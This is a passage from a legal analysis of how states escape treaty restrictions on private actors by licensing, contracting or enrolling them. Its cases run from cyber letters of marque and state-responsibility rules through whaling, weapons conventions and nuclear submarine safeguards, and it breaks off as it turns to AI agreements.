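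The directors' approval could become a formality if companies submit hundreds of proposals, particularly as the memorandum requires the Center to automate parts of the programme where appropriate. Hardy instead expects the terms to be too poor to attract the companies the government needs.

### Which treaties restrict it

The Declaration of Paris does not restrict the programme, because the United States never joined it and it deals only with war at sea. A party such as Britain could rely only on the second reason. Applying the Declaration to hackers would require arguing that "privateering" means any licensed private attack, but its parties have not used the word that way.

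Under Lee's bill, if Congress also authorised traditional letters of marque, the President could let the holder of a cyber licence operate "at sea, on land, in air, or in space". An armed private ship sent out on those terms to capture vessels would be a privateer in the ordinary sense, but the Declaration would still not bind the United States.

The mercenary treaties also do not fit these companies well, because action against a criminal gang is not normally part of an armed conflict and the United States has not joined the 1989 convention.

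The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty of 2001, is more relevant, and the United States is a party. It requires each party to criminalise acts including intentional access to a computer system "without right" and serious interference with data or systems. These are the acts that companies would perform under the memorandum. The Convention also provides for extradition and mutual help in investigations.

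The Convention's offences cover only acts committed "without right", which leaves room for redesignation. The drafters explained in their official commentary that the offences do not affect conduct under lawful government authority, such as the investigation of crime. The United States can therefore argue that a company with a federal contract and written approval is not acting "without right". In the terms used for the invented rules on merchant ships, the Convention is close to a ban on acting without a state's authority, to which a licence is a defence.

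But the Convention does not provide that one state's authority is valid on another's territory. Article 32 lets a party access computer data stored in another party's territory without that state's permission only if the data is publicly available or someone with the legal right to disclose it consents. Data on a gang's private server will rarely meet either condition. The drafters could not agree on other kinds of cross-border access and did not rule them all out, so it would be too strong to say that Article 32 prohibits the American programme. But it does not permit the programme either, and it deals with access to data, whereas an effects operation may destroy data.

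The Convention therefore restricts the United States only weakly. It requires the country to have a law against hacking, which it already has, and does not clearly forbid the government to exempt its own contractors. Russia and China are not parties. The companies face a greater danger from the hacking laws that the Convention requires other parties to pass.

### Why American approval gives no immunity abroad

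A country's criminal law normally covers acts that take effect on its territory. If an engineer in Virginia wipes a server in Germany, a German prosecutor can ask whether German law allowed it. The memorandum directs the Center to respect the United States' international obligations, but a president cannot suspend another country's criminal code, so the American approval can at most remove criminal liability under American law. Foreign courts would also have no duty to follow the ban on lawsuits "in any court" in Lee's bill.

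A letter of marque protected its holder abroad only because other states accepted it. Under the laws of war, a belligerent could capture enemy ships at sea, and an enemy who caught a licensed privateer was expected to hold him as a prisoner of war. Once states had agreed to abolish the practice, the licence lost much of its protective value, and by 1912 France was ready to prosecute privateers from other signatory states. States have never agreed on a comparable rule to protect private companies that hack criminals in peacetime.

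A contractor might instead claim the immunity that international law gives foreign officials for some official acts. Whether this immunity covers hacking is uncertain even for officials, and Weinstein and colleagues warn that it may not protect government-backed operators. The United States would also find it awkward to defend such a claim, because in March 2025 its Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, with hacking on behalf of China's security services. An American company's employees could face similar charges in China, and a third country they visited might arrest and extradite them.

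The National (2026) predicted that Schweikert's bill could provoke states that saw private American hackers as a breach of their sovereignty, and Crowell & Moring warn that adversaries may start to treat the companies as combatants. In an armed conflict, this could expose the companies' staff to attack. Because the staff remain civilians outside the armed forces, they would also lack a soldier's protection from prosecution for taking part.

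The federal control that companies need under American law may also work against them abroad. Proof that a company acted on written federal orders is good evidence for its defence at home, but the same orders make it easier for the target's government to attribute the intrusion to the United States.

Permission from the country hosting the server would remove most of this risk, because that country's authorities could make the operation lawful under their law. The memorandum allows for this because its procedures must ensure that operations affecting American obligations under international law first receive any necessary authorisation. It does not expressly require the host country's consent. Where officials protect the criminals, asking for consent could alert them to the operation.

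## What a state becomes responsible for when it adopts a private actor

Whether the United States is responsible for what its hacking contractors do abroad depends on the rules of attribution. The main statement of these rules is the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts generally accept the ones on attribution as customary law, which binds states without their signing anything.

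Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A state that enrols a private force is therefore not liable if the force does only what the state may lawfully do. Prussia's volunteer ships, for example, could have sunk French warships throughout the war of 1870 without making Prussia liable to France.

### Four grounds for attribution

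States are not normally responsible for what private people do. The articles make several exceptions, four of which matter most when a state adopts a private actor.

Article 4 makes a state responsible for its organs, such as its army, police and ministries. Any body with this status under the state's own law is an organ, but a body without it can be one too. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that a state cannot escape responsibility for a body that really acts as its organ "merely by denying it that status under its own law".

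Article 5 covers companies and other bodies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for how the company uses those powers, but not for how it sells tickets. The state need not own the company or control the particular act. The category is narrow because the law must specifically grant public authority. A general right of self-defence is not enough. In a law-journal article, Maddocks finds that it is still unclear which activities count as governmental.

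Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. In the typical case, a state employs private people as auxiliaries, or sends them to a neighbouring country as "volunteers", without giving them any official position.

Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, attributed the continuing occupation, but not the initial attack, to Iran because Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it.

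These grounds treat disobedience differently. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs, and for bodies exercising governmental authority, even when they exceed their powers or ignore instructions, if they act in an official capacity. Article 8 has no such extension, so if a contractor without public powers breaks away from the state's control during an operation, the state is probably not responsible for what he does next. The rule for armed forces is especially broad. The International Law Commission cites Additional Protocol I, which makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts" by members of its forces.

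An older case involved a ship much like the auxiliaries of 1898. The US Navy bought a merchant steamer, the *Zafiro*, to supply its squadron in Asia, and kept a Chinese civilian crew aboard. Some of the crew looted British property ashore in the Philippines. In *The Zafiro* (1925), the British-American Claims Arbitral Tribunal found the United States liable because the ship was in public service and its officers had let the crew go ashore uncontrolled.

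### How much control is enough

Article 8 does not specify how much control a state must have. The ICJ set a strict test in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought over American support for the contras, rebels fighting its government. The United States had paid and supplied the contras and helped plan their operations, and Nicaragua argued that everything they did was therefore an American act.

According to the International Law Commission's summary, the Court disagreed because the contras could have committed abuses without American control, even though they depended heavily on American help. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The Court did hold the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, and for certain acts that its agents had directed or taken part in.

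In 1999 the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test. Some of the charges against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, depended on whether the war in Bosnia was international. The Yugoslav army had officially withdrawn from Bosnia in May 1992, but it left officers and weapons to the new Bosnian Serb army, and Belgrade kept paying officers' salaries. The appeals judges asked whether Belgrade had "overall control" of that army, which required a part in planning and supervising its operations as well as financing and equipping it. They found that it did. Belgrade had in effect redesignated part of its own army as a foreign one, and the judges disregarded the change. They therefore ruled that the war was international, without needing to link Belgrade to any particular crime.

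The Commission thought the two decisions conflicted less than they appeared to, because the Tadić case concerned one man's guilt and the rules that applied to the war, while the Nicaragua case concerned a state's responsibility. The ICJ drew a similar distinction in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for genocide. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. Belgrade had given these forces extensive support, but the Court found that they were not an organ of the Serbian state and that Belgrade had neither ordered the massacre nor exercised effective control over it.

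The Court still found that Serbia had breached its own duties to prevent the genocide and to punish those responsible. A state can breach such duties even if the killing is not attributable to it. But the Court awarded Bosnia no money, because it could not conclude that action by Serbia would have averted the genocide.

Gurin reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross sees recent tribunals moving towards overall control as the test for classifying conflicts. Effective control still matters more for a government worried about being sued by another state. It favours governments that use proxies, because the best proof of who ordered an operation is usually in their own files.

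### One sinking under four arrangements

A hypothetical incident shows how much the legal arrangement matters. One night, a captain working for Tern, a company with armed patrol boats, mistakes a foreign fishing boat for a smuggler's and sinks it in the waters of the fishing boat's home country.

Suppose first that Tern is independent and works for a shipping line. The sinking is then a private act, and the boat's owner has to sue Tern. Tern's home state might still be liable for its own failure, for example if it knew that Tern's crews had been attacking boats from its ports and did nothing.

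Now suppose that the home state's coastguard hires Tern to look out for smugglers. The contract alone does not make the state responsible. Article 8 applies if a coastguard officer ordered the sinking, but probably not if the captain fired against orders. If the home state has also passed a law letting Tern's crews stop and search vessels, Tern would be exercising police powers, and the state would be responsible under Article 5 even for a captain who misused them.

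Finally, suppose the state puts the boats and crews into its navy. The fishing boat's owner now has to show only that a naval vessel sank it.

| Tern's position | Sinking ordered by the state | Sinking against the state's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Attributable, though Tern was then hardly independent | Not attributable |
| Contracted, without public powers | Attributable | Probably not attributable |
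| Contracted, with power to stop and search | Attributable | Attributable if the captain was using that power |
| Part of the navy | Attributable | Attributable |

In any of these positions, the state could also make itself responsible afterwards, for example by declaring that the sinking was done in its name and keeping the crew prisoner. Outside armed conflict, even a naval sailor's purely private acts, such as robbing a shop on leave, would not normally be attributable to the state.

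A government that wants armed help with as little liability as possible would therefore choose a loose contract, without public powers or detailed orders. But a loose contract leaves the company private, so it helps least in avoiding a rule against private actors. Incorporating the company is usually the surest way to avoid such a rule, and it brings the state the widest responsibility.

### What the Montreux Document asks of states that hire companies

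The ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009) offers some guidance to states that prefer contracts. Seventeen governments, including the United States, Britain, France and China but not Russia, agreed on it in September 2008 after an initiative by Switzerland and the ICRC. Its first part restates existing law on private military and security companies in armed conflict. It confirms that a contract does not in itself make a state responsible, and it lists when a state is responsible for a company's violations, much as the 2001 articles do.

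It also lists duties the state keeps even when a violation is not attributable to it. A state that hires a company must try to prevent breaches of the laws of war and act against those that occur. It may not contract out tasks that those laws reserve for state officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp.

The second part recommends good practices. Before hiring, a government should decide which services it will not contract out, considering whether the work could draw employees into the fighting. It should check a company's record, training and ability to pay for damage. The contract can require a bond and reparation for people the company harms. Once work starts, officials on site should have authority to oversee it and remove individual employees. The government should also consider giving its courts power to try serious crimes that the company's staff commit abroad.

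The Document creates no new obligations. Its preface describes it as "not a legally binding instrument", and no state has to follow any particular good practice. The duties in the first part bind states only because treaties and customary law already impose them.

The Montreux Document now has the support of 61 states and three international organisations, according to the Swiss FDFA's web page *The Montreux Document*. In *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*, an FDFA interview marking the Document's fifteen years, Swiss officials said that 46 participating states had a specific law on private military and security companies. They did not say how many of those laws the Document had prompted.

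Switzerland's own experience suggests that national law matters more. In 2010 Aegis Defence Services, a large British military company, opened an office there when no federal law regulated such companies. The resulting debate helped produce a Swiss act, in force since 2015, that requires companies to declare security services they plan to provide abroad. The act draws on the Document's good practices but, unlike them, is binding.

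### What the state pays for redesignation

A state that takes over a private actor can escape a restriction on private actors, but it accepts responsibility for the actor's violations of other rules. It must stop any continuing violation and make full reparation, which means restoring the earlier situation where possible and compensating for the remaining loss, including proven lost profits. The articles set no ceiling comparable to the $5,000 bond of an American privateer. The injured state may also take countermeasures by temporarily suspending obligations it owes to the responsible state, in proportion to the injury.

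The state also loses deniability. While a force is nominally private, its sponsor can dispute every order and payment. Gurin recalls the Kremlin insisting in 2014 that its men "are not there". Once a force's members have enrolled, an injured state no longer has to prove that the sponsor controlled each operation.

These consequences deter a government only if someone can enforce them. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, through a treaty or a general declaration. After the Court decided in 1984 that it could hear Nicaragua's claim, the United States stopped taking part. It ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1985, and in 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the case in 1991, before the Court had set any compensation.

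Victims of a force like Wagner have other legal options, but Gurin's survey shows how limited they are. The European Court of Human Rights can consider only events before Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe. An African human rights court and UN committees can hear some complaints against host states. The ICJ would need a government willing to sue, and one that invited the force is unlikely to do so. That government's consent may also make some of the force's conduct lawful towards it. Each forum applies its own tests, so lawyers may have to prove the same events in different ways.

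A state can take countermeasures without going to court, but they work better for powerful states. A small state that suspended a trade agreement with a large one might suffer more than its target.

A state can also adopt a private actor without becoming responsible for any breach. If the private-actor rule was the only rule against the conduct, the state can enrol the actor and continue lawfully. Injured parties then have no legal claim, even though the conduct is attributable to the state. Merchants were in roughly this position after 1856, when navies could still lawfully capture their goods on enemy ships.

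### Whether a change in name only is lawful

A government might add a company's ships to its navy list but leave the owners in charge. This may be enough to attribute the ships' conduct to the state, because under Article 4 a body counts as a state organ if the state's own law classifies it as one. But the state cannot rely on its own law to exempt the ships from a rule against privateers, because under Article 3 an act can be internationally wrongful even if it is lawful under domestic law. The state could therefore become liable for the company's conduct while the rule still applies to the ships.

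The text of the restriction sometimes settles the matter. The 1907 convention requires "direct authority, immediate control", so ships that still took orders from their owners would fail its test. A rule that refers only to "private" persons or to "armed forces" is harder to apply. A court would turn to the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires states to perform their treaties in good faith (Article 26) and to interpret them in good faith, giving the words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose (Article 31).

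Neither article forbids a state from arranging its affairs so that a rule no longer applies. A state that actually takes command of a private fleet is using its freedom to decide who serves in its forces. A state that changes only the fleet's name has a weaker case, because it must defend a reading that would let any government cancel the rule by issuing a certificate, which is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose.

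### How the Court tested Japan's scientific whaling

The ICJ examined an official label of this kind in a case about whaling. The 1946 whaling convention allows a government to license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and exempts this whaling from the convention's other rules. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which runs the convention, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research hunt in the Antarctic the following season. It gave the permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation established in 1987.

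The first programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, started in 2005 with annual targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. Australia sued in 2010.

In its summary of the judgment, the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the Court accepted that states have discretion over permits but held that whether a hunt is for science "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". It asked whether the programme's design and operation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. It did not try to define science or judge the motives of individual officials. Selling the meat did not disqualify the programme either, because the convention allows it. Several facts counted against Japan:

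- The minke target was about twice that of the earlier programme, although the two had largely the same aims.
- The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing.
- Japan killed only 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks, largely for political and logistical reasons.
- The minke catch fell from 853 in the first season to 103 in 2012–13, but Japan kept the same targets while saying that the smaller catch could still produce useful results.
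- Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers after killing about 3,600 minke whales, and neither related to the programme's objectives.

Japan's small catches therefore weakened its case, because they suggested that its scientists had never needed catches as large as the permits allowed. The Court held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for scientific research. It ordered Japan to revoke them and grant no more under the programme.

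Two of the three bans Australia relied on referred to "commercial" whaling, which might have allowed a hunt that was neither commercial nor properly scientific. The Court read the bans as covering all whaling outside the convention's exceptions for science and aboriginal subsistence, because any other reading would undermine the convention's object and purpose. A court could reason similarly against a state that claimed its company was no longer private but could not show that it had become public.

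The precedent has limits. Japan had relabelled the purpose of the hunt rather than the status of the hunters, and the exemption's wording allowed the Court to test that purpose. An exception for members of the armed forces depends only on whether someone belongs to them, so a judge might look for real command and discipline but would have less reason to ask why the person was enrolled. Judges can also disagree about a treaty's purpose. Judge Owada, who dissented, traced the dispute to a disagreement over whether the whaling convention's meaning had evolved with changing attitudes to whales or whether it remained an agreement for managing a natural resource.

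### What Japan did next

Japan said at once that it would comply (UK Human Rights Blog, *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program*, 2014), and it cancelled the next season's Antarctic catch. But the order covered only JARPA II. It did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out future whaling that met the convention's requirements (Payne, *Australia v. Japan*, 2014). Australia had asked for a broader order on future permits, but the Court thought this unnecessary because it expected Japan to take account of the judgment's reasoning.

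In October 2015 Japan changed its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about living resources of the sea. Two months later its fleet left for the Antarctic under a new research programme. The target was 333 minke whales a season, down from 850 but more than three times the catch of 2012–13. Australia could no longer rely on the declaration to challenge the permits before the Court, as it had in 2010.

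Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the convention. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and the next day it resumed commercial whaling in its territorial waters and exclusive economic zone. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic. The moratorium no longer bound Japan, so it no longer needed to justify its whaling as scientific research.

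## Arms control and space treaties that bind states for private conduct

Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else to do so. The convention has no exemption for people whom a government licenses, hires or enrols. The whaling convention, by contrast, exempts whaling that a government licenses for science, which allowed Japan to defend its Antarctic hunt for years. *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, from NACWC, the Indian authority that administers the chemical weapons treaty, shows that India gave the wording of Article I direct effect in its own law.

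### Chemical and biological weapons

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids the state to do. Without this rule, a government could let a company make chemical weapons and claim to have made none itself. Each party must make the prohibited acts crimes, including when its nationals commit them abroad. NACWC's *Information About the Convention* adds that each party must report these measures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants.

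Giving a private maker of chemical weapons official status only worsens the state's legal position. Suppose a company starts making nerve agent for sale. While it acts alone, it commits a crime under national law. If the defence ministry licenses it, the product is still a chemical weapon, and the state has broken Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention by encouraging the work. If the ministry takes over the plant, the state is making chemical weapons itself.

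Official status still matters in one place, the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for law enforcement. The Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose, and it permits toxic chemicals for uses including medicine, industry and "law enforcement". Enforcing the law is mostly a job for the state, so a government has a possible excuse that a private group lacks. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid-based gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 hostages. Over 120 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. Russia could present this as a police operation, which a private security firm could not easily have done. In December 2021 the Convention's parties voted to treat spraying such sedatives as inconsistent with law enforcement. They closed the gap by defining the conduct more precisely and did not change who could claim the exception.

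The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar structure. Article I binds each party "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Article IV requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the same acts on its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. SIPRI's *Appendix 11A*, a study of the Security Council's powers over such weapons, notes that this duty is less detailed than the corresponding one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. For example, Article IV does not expressly require criminal penalties or cover a party's nationals abroad. These omissions help private offenders more than states, because Article I still binds a state when private actors do its work.

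### Private companies in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 takes a different approach. In 1962 the Soviet Union had proposed that only states should carry out activities in space. The United States could not accept this because AT&T's Telstar communications satellite went into orbit that July. The Soviet rule depended on the actor's status, so Washington could probably have met it by putting companies like AT&T under government contract and calling their work state activity.

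Article VI, the compromise, allows private activity but makes each state responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. Private operators also require the state's "authorization and continuing supervision". Under the general rules of attribution, a government can limit its responsibility by keeping a contractor at a distance, but doing so helps it much less in space. If a company put a nuclear weapon into orbit, its state could not argue that the treaty's ban applied only to governments.

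Lawyers disagree about whether everything a private operator does in space counts as the state's own act, or whether the state is responsible only for failing to make the operator comply. Under the second, narrower reading, keeping an operator private gives the state a small advantage, because it might have a defence if it had supervised the operator carefully.

Swarm Technologies, a small American company, tested the duty to authorise in January 2018, when it launched four satellites on an Indian rocket without permission. The Federal Communications Commission had refused its application because the satellites, each about the size of a paperback, might be too small to track. The United States was still responsible for them despite that refusal, and Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle with the Commission. The sum was modest for the space industry, but a company that needs future licences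 has other reasons to obey.

The treaty does not define "national activities" or specify which state is the "appropriate" one to supervise a company with offices in several countries. An operator that dislikes its supervising state could therefore move to one with looser supervision. This is more like giving a mercenary a new nationality than enrolling him, and it still leaves some state responsible, though perhaps a less careful one.

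### A definition that excludes anyone with a licence

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) covers the same weapons as the two conventions, plus nuclear weapons, but unlike them it lets a state avoid its limits on private actors by making those actors official. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every state. According to a Chatham House briefing paper, the resolution imposes three main obligations. States must not support non-state actors that seek these weapons or the means to deliver them, must pass and enforce laws against such actors, and must control the relevant materials at home.

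A footnote in the UN Security Council text defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A state can therefore take an actor outside the definition by authorising it, without making it part of the government. With this wording, the invented rules on merchant ships would have given a licensed captain a complete defence.

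The five permanent members of the Council had good reason to want such wording, because all of them have nuclear weapons and some rely on companies to build them. Private contractors run American weapons laboratories, and Lockheed Martin makes the Trident missile. A total ban on private involvement would have made these companies' work unlawful. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes how the text narrowed from a broad initiative against proliferation to a code of conduct that the five could agree on. That history fits this explanation, although it does not prove that anyone wrote the footnote with contractors in mind.

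The word "lawful" limits the exception, because the resolution leaves states' obligations under the chemical, biological and nuclear treaties unchanged. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, could hardly give anyone lawful authority to make nerve agent. The exception matters most for nuclear weapons in states that are legally allowed to have them or never renounced them, and for missiles, which no general treaty bans.

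A state can also use the definition to disown someone who looked official. In February 2004, less than three months before the vote, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad. He had run a state laboratory for decades but said he had acted without the government's authority, and the president pardoned him the next day. If that account was true, Khan would have been a non-state actor under the resolution despite his government post. If officials had approved the sales, Pakistan itself would have been the proliferator. The definition therefore depends on whether a government authorized the conduct, a fact which that government is best placed to conceal.

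### How nuclear material leaves inspection

Nuclear safeguards agreements contain a related exception, which reclassifies uranium rather than people. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspections, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The promise covers conduct by civilians and soldiers alike, but the inspections cover only material in "peaceful nuclear activities". A submarine reactor is permitted because it is not a bomb, but it falls outside the inspections because its use is military.

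The model for these agreements, known as INFCIRC/153, is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Most states' agreements repeat its paragraph 14 as their own Article 14. It sets out how a state can move material from a civilian to a military use:

1. The state tells the IAEA that it intends to use safeguarded material in a military activity that the NPT does not forbid.
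2. It makes clear that this will not break any earlier promise to use the material only peacefully, such as one made to a foreign supplier. It also makes clear that the material will not go into nuclear weapons while it is outside safeguards.
3. The state and the IAEA negotiate an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
4. The IAEA gives its agreement, which covers only timing, procedures and reporting. It must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".
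5. While safeguards are off, the state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and of any exports.
6. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The ban on weapons stays in force during this process, and only the means of checking it are suspended. The limit on the IAEA's agreement makes this more serious. The judges in the whaling case could ask whether Japan's hunt was reasonable for its stated scientific purpose, but the IAEA cannot ask whether a navy needs as much fuel as it has requested, or at least has no right to the classified information that would answer the question.

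The text is also vague about when the suspension begins. A state might claim that it begins when uranium leaves the enrichment plant, when a factory makes the fuel, or only when the reactor is inside the submarine. The later it begins, the less material escapes ordinary inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) treats this "point of withdrawal" as something each arrangement must settle, along with transfers between militaries and the return of material to safeguards.

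No earlier arrangement exists to copy. Canada announced a plan for nuclear submarines in 1987 but dropped it two years later, before it needed such an arrangement.

### Australia, Brazil and South Korea in 2026

Three states without nuclear weapons are negotiating, and none had finished as of November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*.

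| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 14 | Article 13 of a 1991 agreement shared with Argentina | Article 14 |
| Began talks | 2023 | After a decision in December 2021 | Gave notice in September 2026 |
| Fuel | Weapons-grade uranium, in sealed reactors from its allies | Low-enriched uranium, made at home | Imported low-enriched uranium, made into fuel at home |
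| Position in 2026 | Still negotiating | Still negotiating | First technical meeting on 8 October |

Australia wants eight submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. In a June statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the partners said that talks were continuing on how to inspect the planned facilities, and that IAEA staff had already visited relevant sites and taken environmental samples (Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). They promised that the Agency would still be able to confirm that nobody had diverted declared material. If the final arrangement delivers this, Australia will have accepted closer checks than paragraph 14 requires. The sealed reactors should help, because Australia will not have to handle the fuel.

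Brazil's provision refers to "special procedures" for material in submarine propulsion, whereas paragraph 14 refers to safeguards not applying. The IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024) dates Brazil's decision to open talks to December 2021. In November 2025 the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna told the Board that the technical discussions had sped up and that the IAEA was regularly checking the design of facilities. Brazil's wording may make it easier to keep some form of inspection, but that will not be clear until the text is finished.

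South Korean officials expect technical talks to last throughout 2027. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) gives the mid-2030s as the target for launching the first submarine. One official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not supply nuclear material if the talks went badly, which gives the government a practical reason to cooperate. A supplier can thus insist on conditions that the IAEA cannot impose.

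Rauf (2026) argues in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* that all three programmes exploit critical weaknesses in the NPT and its safeguards. He expects them to involve several thousand kilograms of uranium, some of it enriched to between 93% and 97.3%. The IAEA's rough measure of the amount needed for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

Britain answered such criticism for the AUKUS partners in the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). It said that the NPT's drafters had foreseen naval propulsion and that paragraph 14 exists for exactly this use. This is a strong answer to a charge of evasion, because a state that follows a written procedure is not evading the rule, but it is a weaker answer to Rauf, who objects to the procedure itself.

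Governments also disagree about who should approve the negotiated safeguards arrangements. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China's ambassador told the IAEA Board on 18 November that all member states should decide how to monitor the Korean fuel. The United States replied that the IAEA already has authority to negotiate. Both the Australian and the Korean arrangements will go to the Board "for appropriate action", which could mean a vote to approve them or just a chance to comment.

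The exception may also attract states with less reassuring records. According to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026), Iran now says it needs its enriched uranium, including the stock at 60%, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines. The IAEA estimated that stock at about 440 kilograms before Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran has since kept inspectors out of the attacked enrichment sites, and the state of the stock is uncertain. Claiming a naval purpose does not suspend safeguards, and Iran would still have to complete the steps above. But because that purpose is permitted, it gives Iran an explanation for keeping near-weapons-grade uranium, and the IAEA cannot easily disprove it.

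### Biopreparat and the disguise of a state programme

The treaties above suggest that making private actors official helps a state escape rules on status more than rules on conduct. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a hard test of this idea, because the Biological Weapons Convention is a well-drafted rule on conduct and the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale.

The Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that took custody of its official texts. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other civilian medical products. The defence ministry paid for its secret work, and military officers held many of the senior posts. Biopreparat grew to employ tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, where its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. It also produced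 some real medicines, which made the cover more convincing.

The Soviet Union disguised its own military programme as a civilian one, whereas Prussia in 1870 had tried to make private ships public. The civilian label gave the Soviet Union no legal advantage, because Biopreparat's work broke Article I if it was really a state body, and the government would have had to stop it under Article IV if it had been independent.

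The civilian label helped hide the violation. The Convention allows work with dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, and a fermenter that grows anthrax for a vaccine can also grow it for a bomb. An outsider who cannot see the contracts or the finished product has to guess at the purpose, and a civilian owner makes a peaceful one more believable. Status therefore served as evidence of whether someone was breaking the rule, even though the rule itself did not depend on it.

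The Convention provided no inspectors to check whether facilities were labelled accurately. A party that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, outside the Biopreparat network, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. American officials doubted this but had no right to visit the laboratory.

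The cover began to fail in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. His account led to a private agreement on visits, and British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts still denied the programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open non-military biological sites to one another, with military ones to follow. The Russians inspected American sites that belonged to the drug company Pfizer, but the visits to military sites never took place, so calling a site military again kept inspectors out.

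The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial comparison, because it has both a similar ban and an inspectorate. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, used chemical weapons again in 2017 and 2018 despite inspections, according to OPCW investigators. It is also hard to credit inspections with all of the destruction, since the United States and Russia had agreed to get rid of most of their stockpiles before the Convention came into force.

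The Soviet Union and Syria both denied the facts rather than claim that their weapons were lawful because of who had made or used them. This is probably the main practical difference between the two types of rule. Prussia could publish its plan for a volunteer navy and argue about the law, while a government that breaks a ban on conduct has to keep its activities secret. Secrecy is expensive and one defector can end it, but in the Soviet case it lasted about fifteen years.

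Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose its companies' trade secrets and its military research on defence against biological weapons.

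## Whether existing and proposed AI agreements depend on who the developer is

No treaty in force in late 2026 limits how large an AI system anyone may train. In July, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) described efforts towards such an agreement as still in very early stages, and governments have not moved much further since. They have produced a human rights convention, a European regulation, a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, and a dialogue between the United States and China. Researchers have drafted treaties that would go much further.

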